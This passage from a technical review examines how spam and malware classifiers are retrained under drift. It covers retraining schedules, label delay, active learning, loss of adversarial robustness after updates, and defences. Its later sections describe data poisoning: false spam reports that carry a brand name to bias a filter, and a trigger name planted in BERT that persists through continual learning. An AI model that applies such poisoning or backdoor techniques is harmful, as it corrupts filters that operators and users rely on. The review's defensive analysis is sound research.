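The schedule did best on all three, although a trigger should do better when a change is sudden. The triggers did worse because they fired at the wrong times. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the drift, in response to random variation. ADWIN fired too rarely, and under gradual drift it used only 30% of its retrainings. Dasari gave it a window of 500 results, and by the formula above, an even split of that window requires a change of about 17 points for ADWIN to fire.

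On the simulated data, the triggers did slightly better than the schedule when the drift alternated between two states, much as seasonal scams come and go. The error threshold scored 60.1% and the schedule 56.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The drift Dasari simulated was harsher than most changes in spam. The rule that determined the correct labels changed so much that a model without retraining did little better than guessing. The comparison also used a simple linear classifier and assumed that every correct label arrived immediately. It is good evidence that triggers are hard to tune, but the size of the schedule's advantage may differ for a language-model filter.

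Two practical problems are likely to affect spam filters too. If retraining and deployment take longer than the interval between scheduled retrainings, the operator will miss some of them. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but retraining and deployment took 520, so only about half the scheduled retrainings happened. Rare classes can also cause false alarms. On payment data with 3.5% fraud, ADWIN triggered all its allowed retrainings before the drift in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Many input features had changed, but the model had not consistently got worse. Spam can likewise change topics without getting past a filter.

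Most detectors also ignore what a retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, define the total cost over H periods as

α × (number of retrainings) + the sum of the current model's error rates in all H periods.

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. This objective allows for jumps as well as a steady decline. Regol and colleagues also prove that the best plan never has more than H − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest change in the error rate that training one period later can cause. In the invented example, counting only spam, α is 0.4 and L is 0.002, so retraining cannot be worth its cost if the operator will replace the filter within 15 weeks. The bound is loose, since with a steady decline even one retraining is worth its cost only if the filter stays in use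 for more than about 28 weeks.

Their own method forecasts the errors of current and future models from the records of past ones, then retrains only if, by a cautious estimate, doing so would lower the total cost. They compared it with several detectors on seven datasets. On electricity prices, one version of the ADWIN detector retrained once on average whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The best plan, chosen with perfect knowledge of the future, had 5.6 retrainings on average when retraining was cheap and none when it was expensive.

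The choice of retraining policy hardly matters when a classifier decays little. The dataset closest to spam contained Yelp reviews, which the model had to classify as legitimate or not. On this dataset, the forecasting method's total cost was only 0.4% lower than ADWIN's, and perfect foresight would have saved another 1.4%.

Slower decay also means fewer retrainings. *TIF* (2025) trains Android malware detectors to rely on features that stay stable over time. When detectors were updated in response to a fall in F1, its method needed 38 updates and a rival method needed 65, so labeling costs were 41.5% lower with *TIF*. This update rule requires the operator to know the true F1 at all times, but in practice the labels needed to calculate it arrive late.

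### Continuous updating on domain names

*DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) compares yearly retraining with continuous learning over several years. The data are domain names rather than message text. Some malware generates large numbers of domain names through which it can contact its controllers, and the classifier has to tell these from ordinary names. As with spam, attackers change their methods to avoid detection. However, a domain name contains far less information than a message, and the malicious labels are much more reliable than users' spam reports because they came from reverse-engineered malware.

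The researchers' model, also called DRIFT, is a transformer, the same type of neural network as BERT. They trained it on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on each year from 2020 to 2025. Without updates, the share of malicious names it missed rose from 4.0% to 6.7%. The share of ordinary names it wrongly flagged rose more, from 3.3% to 9.7%. An operator who updated only the malicious examples would not address this larger increase.

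They then updated DRIFT and three older models in two ways. For periodic retraining, they trained a new model from scratch each year on all the data since 2017. For continuous learning, they trained the previous year's model for one epoch on the latest year's data. With DRIFT, they updated only the final classification layers.

Both approaches reduced the decay, and continuous learning generally did better. DRIFT with continuous learning had the highest F1 in every test year. Lee and colleagues conclude that DRIFT had already learned most of the features needed to recognize new malicious names during pretraining, so adjusting the decision boundary was enough.

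The retrained models started from scratch and used the whole history, while the continuously updated ones started from an existing model and used only the latest year. The updated models' advantage could therefore come from their starting point or from giving recent data more weight. Retraining from scratch on a sliding window would have separated the two explanations, because it also gives recent data more weight.

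Continuous learning also takes much less computation. Training DRIFT from scratch took about 75 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, whereas the yearly update adjusted only a small part of the model in a single pass. By the interval formula, dividing C by 100 divides the best interval by 10, from 20 weeks to two in the invented example. C falls by less if labels and testing make up most of it.

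### A filter's version history

Zeynalov and Mammadli's filter combines DistilBERT with the time since the sender's previous message. They list the three versions that went into production.

| Version | Validation messages | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15,000 | 71.7% | 65.1% | 93.6% |
| Second | 15,000 | 82.0% | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| Third | 20,000 | 82.4% | 77.5% | 91.3% |

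The first version wrongly flagged about 50% of legitimate messages and the second about 28%, assuming that half the messages in each validation set were spam, which fits the figures. But recall fell by two points from the first version to the second. The third version's results differ little from the second's, and the small change may come from the messages tested, since its validation set was a different size.

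The version names appear to include dates, May 2, 2026 for the first version and May 6 for the other two. Three versions in five days look more like early corrections to a new product than a response to drift. The table doesn't give an old version's scores on newer messages, so it can't be used to measure decay. It shows that an operator can replace a language-model filter within days, but gives no guidance on how often to do it.

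The researchers also describe a larger model that would process each sender's message history. They expect it to recognize bursts of messages from one number even if the sender rewords each copy. If they are right, the filter might need retraining less often when the wording changes. They have not evaluated this model, and the production figures are not evidence for their expectation.

### Late and missing labels

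A retraining can use only the labels that have arrived. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) writes o_i for the time when the label of message i becomes available, with o_i = ∞ if it never does. The labeled data available at time t are then

S_t = { (x_i, y_i) : i ≤ t and o_i ≤ t }.

If every label takes d weeks to arrive, the retrained filter starts out d weeks behind current spam. In the interval formula, this delay adds kVad to the weekly cost. The added cost doesn't depend on the retraining interval T, so changing T can't reduce it and the best interval stays the same. In the invented example, a four-week delay adds $40 a week.

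Label delay does more harm after a sudden change. *DT-GOL* (2026) gives an example in which drift starts at step 5,000 and labels take 500 steps to arrive. Until step 5,500, every new label describes data from before the change, so neither a detector that monitors errors nor a continuously updated model can react to the change.

Waiting longer can make labels more accurate. Antivirus verdicts on malware settle slowly, and repeated training amplifies wrong labels. *SEED* (2026) therefore considers waiting 1, 3 or 11 months before adding newly labeled samples to the stored examples it repeatedly trains on. A spam filter's operator faces a similar choice between using the first few user reports and waiting for more.

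*ADAPT* (2025) proposes using a malware detector's own predictions as labels, called pseudo-labels, until real ones arrive. A spam filter retrained this way can get worse at catching evasive spam. In Zeynalov and Mammadli's test, about 7,800 messages scored below 0.30, and 744 of them, nearly 10%, were spam. Labeling all of these messages ham would have taught the next version to deliver similar spam.

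The filter itself prevents some labels from arriving. The platform that Zeynalov and Mammadli studied holds back some messages, so the carriers never judge them. The remaining labels are therefore not a random sample of the messages senders tried to send.

Sometimes new training examples are available for only one class. Spam traps, for example, supply plenty of fresh spam but no ham. Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested the effect on another recipient's email, collected over 11 months. Adding new examples of both classes gave the best results. Adding only spam reduced missed spam but increased blocked ham, and adding only ham did the reverse. Updating one class was still better overall than updating neither. Their filter used logistic regression and included message headers, so the size of the effect could differ for a language model.

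### Choosing which messages to label

Labeling every message is impossible, so active learning selects the messages the filter should learn most from. Martins da Cruz and Cormack describe a common rule, which is to request labels for messages that score close to the threshold. The filter is least sure about these messages, and labeling them can move the boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

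Zeynalov and Mammadli did not test active learning, but their score counts allow an estimate of how well this rule would work. Of the 20,000 messages, 1,108 scored between 0.20 and 0.50. Labeling all of those would uncover about 350 of the 872 missed spam messages, compared with about 48 for a random sample of the same size. The other 520 or so are among the 7,112 messages that scored below 0.20. The rule would never select these, so labelers would not see spam whose disguise makes the filter confident that it is legitimate.

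An operator can cover this gap by spending part of the labeling budget on a random sample of delivered messages, if privacy rules allow staff to read them. Suppose 2% of delivered messages are spam. A weekly sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 spam messages, and rarely more than 30 by chance. If a new disguise doubled the share, the sample would contain about 40, which would usually stand out in the first week. The sample doesn't depend on users' reports or the filter's confidence, and it also provides an estimate of *a* for the interval formula.

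Finding disguised messages matters because active learning aimed at ordinary drift may do little against deliberate evasion. In malware detection, McFadden and colleagues found that active learning recovered much of the clean performance lost to drift but barely reduced the attack success rate.

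## What updates do to robustness learned earlier

Operators usually update a filter on recent mail, and most of that mail is undisguised. Such an update can improve recall on new scams while undoing adversarial training. In the road toll example, the update lowered the score of the message with digits from 0.86 to 0.62. A better retraining schedule would not have prevented this, because the mail in the update caused the damage.

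### Why clean messages can undo hardening

Let g_new be the gradient of the average loss on the new messages, and g_adv the gradient of the average loss on old adversarial examples. One training step of size η subtracts η g_new from the weights. If the step is small, it changes the loss on the old adversarial examples by about

−η (g_new · g_adv).

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the step also improves resistance to the old disguises. When they conflict, the step weakens that resistance. Ordinary training never calculates g_adv, so it does nothing to avoid the conflict.

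An invented filter with two features shows how an update can conflict with robustness learned earlier. Its spam score is σ(3p + 2d − 1), where p measures how many payment words it recognizes and d is 1 if the message has digits inside words. The plain toll message has p = 1 and d = 0, and scores 0.88. Disguising it with digits halves p but sets d to 1, so the score rises to 0.92. The operator then trains the filter on recent ham that includes many messages like "c u l8r", and the weight on d falls from 2 to 0. The filter now blocks less ham and still gives the plain message 0.88, but the disguised message scores 0.62, which is below the blocking threshold of 0.80, so it gets through.

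Omar and Mohaisen claimed that retraining has this effect on language models but did not measure it directly. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, provide some indirect evidence. They ran six attacks, using film and product reviews, on ten pairs of public text classifiers. In each pair, a developer had made the newer model by fine-tuning the older one. In eight pairs, all with BERT-type models, the newer model was easier to fool, by 16.8 percentage points on average. In the other two, which used Electra models, the newer model was harder to fool. Qin and colleagues suggest that Electra's pretraining may help because it teaches the model to spot replaced words, but two pairs are too few to establish that.

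The 16.8-point increase probably overstates the effect of a routine spam update, because fine-tuning often changed the task as well as the data. Judging by the models' names, the two largest increases, both above 30 points, came from turning a financial sentiment model into a classifier of environmental and social topics, and a hate-speech model into a detector of harassment in Spanish. English reviews are a poor match for either newer model's task. Qin and colleagues do not describe any of the models as adversarially trained, so the experiment shows a loss of whatever robustness ordinary training had given them.

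Fine-tuning also left many old weaknesses in place. When disguising a text had fooled the older model, an attack starting from the same text fooled the newer one 78.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for texts in general. A spammer who knows which messages are easy to disguise may therefore still benefit from starting with those messages after an update.

### Training only on the newest attack

An update can cause forgetting even if it consists entirely of adversarial examples. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this directly, though on images, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a classifier of small color photographs to resist one attack, then updated it for three more in turn. The table shows the results when each update used only the newest attack.

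| Newest attack in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under small pixel changes | Accuracy under spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% |
| Spatial distortion | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Pixel changes with a different limit | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% |
| Color shifts | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% |

When the model learned to resist distortion, its robustness to pixel changes fell by 24 points. The next update restored that robustness, because its attack also changed pixel values, but it lowered accuracy under distortion almost to where it started. Accuracy on unaltered images rose throughout the last two updates, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed these losses.

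Similarly, updating a spam filter against homoglyphs could weaken its resistance to misspellings. Spammers can easily revive old techniques, so an operator cannot assume that a disguise is gone for good just because nobody has used it recently.

### What an update can include

Most remedies add something to the loss on new messages. With all of them in place, the update minimizes

L_new(θ) + α L_fresh(θ) + β L_stored(θ) + λ R(θ).

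L_new is the loss on new, unaltered messages. L_fresh is the loss on the same messages altered to attack the current filter, and L_stored is the loss on adversarial examples kept from earlier training. R is a penalty for changing the filter too much. The weights α, β and λ set the importance of each remedy.

**Replaying stored examples.** The operator keeps a sample of old disguised messages and mixes them into every update. This makes g_adv part of the training gradient, so forgetting the old disguises raises the loss. Replay takes little compute, but the stored examples were made to fool an earlier version of the filter. Repeating them too often can also reduce robustness. In a translation experiment with altered word endings, *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) reports a large gain in robustness after one pass through the adversarial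 examples. Three more passes made the model less robust to newly generated ones.

Updates also need to replay unaltered messages. *It's Morphin' Time!* found that preserving the translation model's performance on unaltered text required its whole original training set, because random subsets were not enough. *VAULT* (2025) also warns that training only on adversarial examples can reduce performance on the original data, in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its best result, 92.60% accuracy, came from mixing the two kinds of examples in a ratio of one to four. The original examples are the smaller group in the paper's formula but the larger one in its discussion, so the paper gives no clear guidance on the proportion.

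To generate fresh training examples, the operator applies old and new attacks to recent messages, using the current filter as the target. This trains the filter to recognize new scams disguised with older techniques, which stored examples cannot do. *EvoMail* (2025), a proposed defence against spam and phishing, rewards its attack program for emails that get past the filter and for emails unlike any in its memory. The second reward discourages the program from repeating the same successful trick. *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) uses a GPT-4o model to rewrite both phishing and legitimate emails, with the detector's mistakes guiding the next attempt. Including legitimate emails should make the detector less likely to treat the rewriting itself as a sign of fraud.

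Dai and colleagues tested a combination of these two remedies. They kept the same images throughout, but at each update they could attack those images again with every attack known so far. The next table gives the results after all three updates. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks on it.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Spatial distortion | All four attacks |
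|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| One known attack per batch | 86.6% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
| Worst known attack for each image | 83.6% | 57.5% | 36.0% |

Returning to old attacks prevented most of the forgetting but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three to seven points compared with training only on the newest attack. Training a new model from scratch on the worst of the four attacks did slightly better still, at 37.4% in the last column, but took 61 hours. With one known attack per batch and the penalty, initial training and all three updates took 27 hours in total. On the two other image collections, training from scratch did better than updating.

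**Penalizing changes in the scores.** The penalty in the table discourages the model from changing its raw scores when an attack alters the image. Let r₁ and r₂ be the average of the largest shifts in those scores that two attacks can cause. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference between the model's average losses under the two attacks is at most

M (r₁ + r₂) + a sampling error,

where M limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model cannot be strong against one and weak against the other. But when an update uses only the newest attack, the penalty controls only that attack's r, and the old attack's r can still grow. This fits the table, where the penalty without old attacks left accuracy under distortion at 25.8%.

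**Penalizing changes in the weights.** Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, holds back the weights that mattered most to earlier learning. In its standard form, the penalty is

R(θ) = ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where θ_i* is the value of weight i before the update. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the old data are to that weight. Suppose the new messages alone would move a weight by one unit, and the penalty pulls it back with equal strength. The weight then moves half a unit. If F_i is four times as large, it moves only a fifth of a unit.

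Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects only the weights that matter for the old data used to calculate their importance, F_i. If an operator calculates F_i from unaltered mail, a weight that matters only for disguised messages gets a low value, and the update can change it freely. The calculation should therefore include adversarial examples. EWC can also restrict weight changes too much, which makes the filter slow to learn a new scam.

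Few experiments have tested these remedies on text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) trained language models on a sequence of tasks, including recognizing emotions, sorting news and summarizing articles, then attacked the models. Its combination of three training methods gave the best robustness, and the gains held when the tasks came in a different order. The robustness scores average results from attacks on the models' embeddings with results from synonym swaps and typing errors, so they do not show how well the models resisted just the alterations a spammer could make. A spam filter also keeps the same task as spam changes, which may make forgetting less severe.

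### Drift and attack in Android malware

The best test of updating under drift comes from Android malware detection. McFadden and colleagues combined adversarial training with active learning in detectors trained on apps from 2021 or 2022, then ran the detectors on later apps. Their dataset has 224,965 apps, about a tenth of them malicious.

The researchers hardened the malware detectors in 15 rounds. In each round, a program learned to disguise malware by adding pieces of code from harmless apps, and the researchers added the examples that evaded detection to the training data. Active learning added 400 apps a month, chosen because the detector classified them with low confidence. Under a fifth policy, robust active learning, the researchers also ran one round of attacks on each month's newly collected malware and added the results to the update.

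The table shows results averaged over a three-year evaluation, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. An attacker with full access knows the model and its scores, while one with limited access sees only the model's verdicts.

| Training and updating | F1 | Attack success, full access | Attack success, limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
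| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning alone raised F1 by 23.1 points but barely reduced attack success. Adversarial training alone nearly eliminated successful attacks but raised F1 by only 2.8 points. Learning to recognize new malware and learning to resist disguises are therefore largely separate problems. With an F1 of 29.5, the detectors that had only adversarial training were missing much of the malware, raising many false alarms, or both, so many malware authors may not have needed a disguise.

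Active learning on an adversarially trained detector raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%, because the monthly updates contained no adversarial examples. The 19.4% is an average, so the rate may have been higher by the end. A steady rise from near zero would have reached about 39% in the last month. Adding new adversarial examples to each update prevented nearly all of the loss of robustness, and F1 was statistically indistinguishable from that of active learning alone.

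The near-zero rates call for some caution because the attackers in this table kept the same methods while the detectors changed. In a separate experiment, attackers with full access got 9.9% of previously caught malware past the hardened detectors, probably because they had learned to attack those detectors specifically. An attacker who relearned after every update might also succeed more than 0.6% of the time against robust active learning.

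Attacks succeeded far more often when they used new techniques. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the available code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an attacker with all the fragments. A monthly update that uses only known attacks can keep a filter robust to those attacks without preparing it for new ones.

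Drift and attack should be separate problems for spam filters too, since a filter can learn this month's scams without learning this month's disguises. The size of the effects may differ, though. The malware detectors lost far more clean performance over time than the spam filters tested on later mail, so active learning had more to restore. The malware attacker could only add code, which is more like padding spam with innocent text than misspelling it. The detectors also used lists of app features and did not start from a pretrained language model. Updating a language model changes weights that plain and disguised messages share, so a spam filter could lose robustness faster than the malware detectors did, or pretraining could slow the loss.

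### ACAT

Robust active learning needs a program to invent disguises. elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, propose collecting the disguises that real senders use. Their system works in four steps:

1. The spam filter classifies each message as it arrives.
2. Later, a second model, the adversarial detector, looks at the values the filter calculated for the message in an inner layer. A small change in the text can cause a large change in these values, which may reveal that a sender altered the message to fool the filter.
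3. The program collects the flagged messages and duplicates some from the smaller class until it has equal numbers of spam and ham.
4. At intervals, the filter trains on these messages, using either EWC or plain fine-tuning.

Running the detector separately keeps the filter fast. Classifying 10,000 messages took 12.6 seconds, compared with 41.7 seconds when the detector examined each message before the decision. But a disguised message has already reached the inbox by the time the detector finds it.

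elShehaby and colleagues tested ACAT on 11,209 Enron-Spam emails. Their filter was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions, and it classified 98.07% of the unaltered test emails correctly. They used TextFooler to produce 505 emails that fooled it, paired them with the originals, and duplicated some to balance the classes. This gave the detector 1,264 examples. On a fifth of them, it caught every altered email and wrongly flagged 7% of the normal ones. The duplication seems to have come before the split, so copies of the same email could have been in both training and test data, which would inflate these figures.

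They then retrained the filter three times and tested it on a mixture of altered and unaltered emails.

| Retraining method | Accuracy on mixed test emails | Accuracy on original training emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 99.55% |
| EWC, three sessions | 88.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Plain fine-tuning, three sessions | 96.4% | As low as 97.81% |

elShehaby and colleagues call the difference between the methods insignificant because the confidence intervals mostly overlap. Their own figures contradict this. From the five test runs and the standard deviations they report, the 95% interval after three sessions is about 86.5% to 89.5% for EWC and 94.8% to 97.9% for plain fine-tuning. The intervals do not overlap after the earlier sessions either. EWC preserved performance on old mail but gave up more than eight points on the test that included altered emails.

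The experiment does not test whether robustness survives an update. It used only one attack, so the filter had no earlier attack to forget, and elShehaby and colleagues measured forgetting only on unaltered training emails. They also do not describe attacking the retrained filters again. The results show that a filter can learn from disguised messages in small batches without getting much worse at classifying ordinary mail. A pretrained language model might behave differently.

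### When the detector misses an attack

ACAT's detector learned only from TextFooler's word replacements, and homoglyphs or a complete rewrite may affect the filter's internal values differently. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reports that hardening on two attacks carried over almost perfectly to other attacks of the same class, but this does not show that a detector trained on word replacements would recognize attacks of a different class.

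If the detector misses a new disguise, the messages that use it don't enter the retraining data, so the filter keeps delivering them however often the operator updates it. Senders who copy whatever succeeds will drift towards disguises the detector misses, even if they don't know the detector exists.

If the operator also uses the filter's own verdicts as labels, each update strengthens the mistake, and EWC may help to preserve it.

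When disguised messages are rare, most of the messages the detector flags could also be false alarms. Suppose senders have disguised 100 of 10,000 incoming messages. At the rates in the experiment, the detector would flag all 100, along with 693 of the 9,900 normal messages, so only about one flagged message in eight would be disguised. This problem doesn't show up in the experiment's results because it used equal numbers of altered and normal emails.

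Flagged messages also need a spam or ham label before the filter can train on them, and elShehaby and colleagues do not explain where it would come from in real use. Reversing the filter's own label would work for adversarial examples, which are messages the filter got wrong, but it would mislabel nearly all of the 693 normal messages, because the filter usually classifies those correctly. People would therefore have to check the flagged messages, which removes some of the saving. They could also check a random sample of delivered mail to find what the detector missed.

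### Learning from spam reports

User reports also supply messages that the filter and detector missed, but anyone can submit a report. A spammer, competitor or prankster can report legitimate messages as spam and so influence the next version of the filter. This is data poisoning, an attack on the training data rather than on the messages being classified.

SpamDam collects its spam from public complaints on Twitter and Weibo, so Li and colleagues tested how much damage false complaints could do. They assumed an attacker controls hundreds of accounts but cannot alter the legitimate messages in the training data. Their 76,577 spam messages came from nearly 61,000 accounts, and they considered it realistic for an attacker to supply up to 5% of the spam. At 1%, the attacker would supply roughly 640 of the training messages.

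In the untargeted version of the attack, the attacker reports ordinary tweets as spam to make the filter worse in general. False reports at rates of up to 5% lowered recall from 99.53% to 97.93% at worst and hardly affected the false-positive rate. Most of the drop in recall had already occurred at 1%, so some of it may reflect chance differences between training runs. The false-positive rate jumped, to 25.8%, only when half the reported spam was false.

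Targeted poisoning was far more effective. Li and colleagues inserted a well-known brand name, such as "google", at a random place in ordinary tweets and added them to the training data labeled as spam. When these false reports made up 1% of the spam, the filter flagged up to 54% of other harmless tweets containing the chosen name, while its overall accuracy fell by only 1.58 points. When they made up more than 15%, it flagged nearly all harmless tweets containing the name.

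A small number of false spam reports can change how a filter treats a word if they all contain that word. In an invented example, a brand name appears in 50 spam and 10 ham messages in the training data, so a message containing it is five times as likely to be spam as ham. Adding 640 false spam reports that contain the name raises the ratio to 69 to one. If the reports had no word in common, their effect would be spread across thousands of words and would hardly change the ratio for any of them.

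The attacker can also insert the brand name into real spam and report that. A person checking the reports would correctly confirm each message as spam, yet the filter could still learn to associate the name with spam. Li and colleagues report high success rates for this version too, but they do not describe first removing tweets that the unpoisoned filter would have flagged, as they did in the version with ordinary tweets. Their unpoisoned filter flagged most of the ham in a test that included ordinary tweets, so the poisoning may have caused fewer of the flags than the success rates suggest. A filter trained on balanced data might resist both versions better.

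Replaying stored examples during updates can make poisoning last. *Amnesia* (2026) warns that repeated replay can worsen small-scale poisoning, and that an attacker may interfere with the choice of examples. In a test of BERT on newsgroup posts, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) planted a baseball player's name as a trigger during the first of ten training stages. Adding the name to a post about hockey made the model label it baseball, and the trigger kept working through every later stage. The model was trained with a method designed to prevent forgetting, and such methods can preserve a planted mistake as well as useful robustness.

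### Protecting the training data

Li and colleagues recommend cleaning reported messages before training, possibly with a list of protected brand names, but they did not test this defence. If the operator discarded every report that named a bank, the filter would lose its examples of people impersonating that bank. The operator could instead replace the name with a neutral placeholder in both spam and legitimate mail. This would keep the rest of each message and stop the filter from learning to treat the bank's name as a sign of spam. The operator would have to make the same replacement in incoming mail.

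More ham in the training data would also help. Six hundred false reports containing a brand name have less influence if the data also include thousands of genuine messages from that company. Companies that send many notifications could supply examples without revealing customers' private mail, and training on these would help the filter distinguish real notices from imitations.

Limits on reporting make the attack harder. An operator can count only a few reports from each account, give less weight to new accounts, and hold back a batch of reports if one word suddenly becomes much more common. These checks work poorly against an attacker who builds up old accounts and reports slowly. They also delay the response to a real spam campaign, which may cause a similar jump in one word because its messages often share a brand name.

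As a last check before release, the operator can test the updated filter on recent unaltered mail and on new attacks from every known family of disguises, then compare the results with the old filter's. Testing it on a separate set of trusted messages from frequently imitated companies would reveal brand-name poisoning. In SpamDam's test, poisoning lowered overall accuracy by less than two points, but the same effect could cause more than 100 of 200 genuine messages from the targeted company to be wrongly flagged. The operator should keep these test messages out of the training data and save the previous filter and its training data. If poisoning is discovered later, further training on clean mail may not remove it, so it is safer to return to the previous filter and retrain without the suspect reports.
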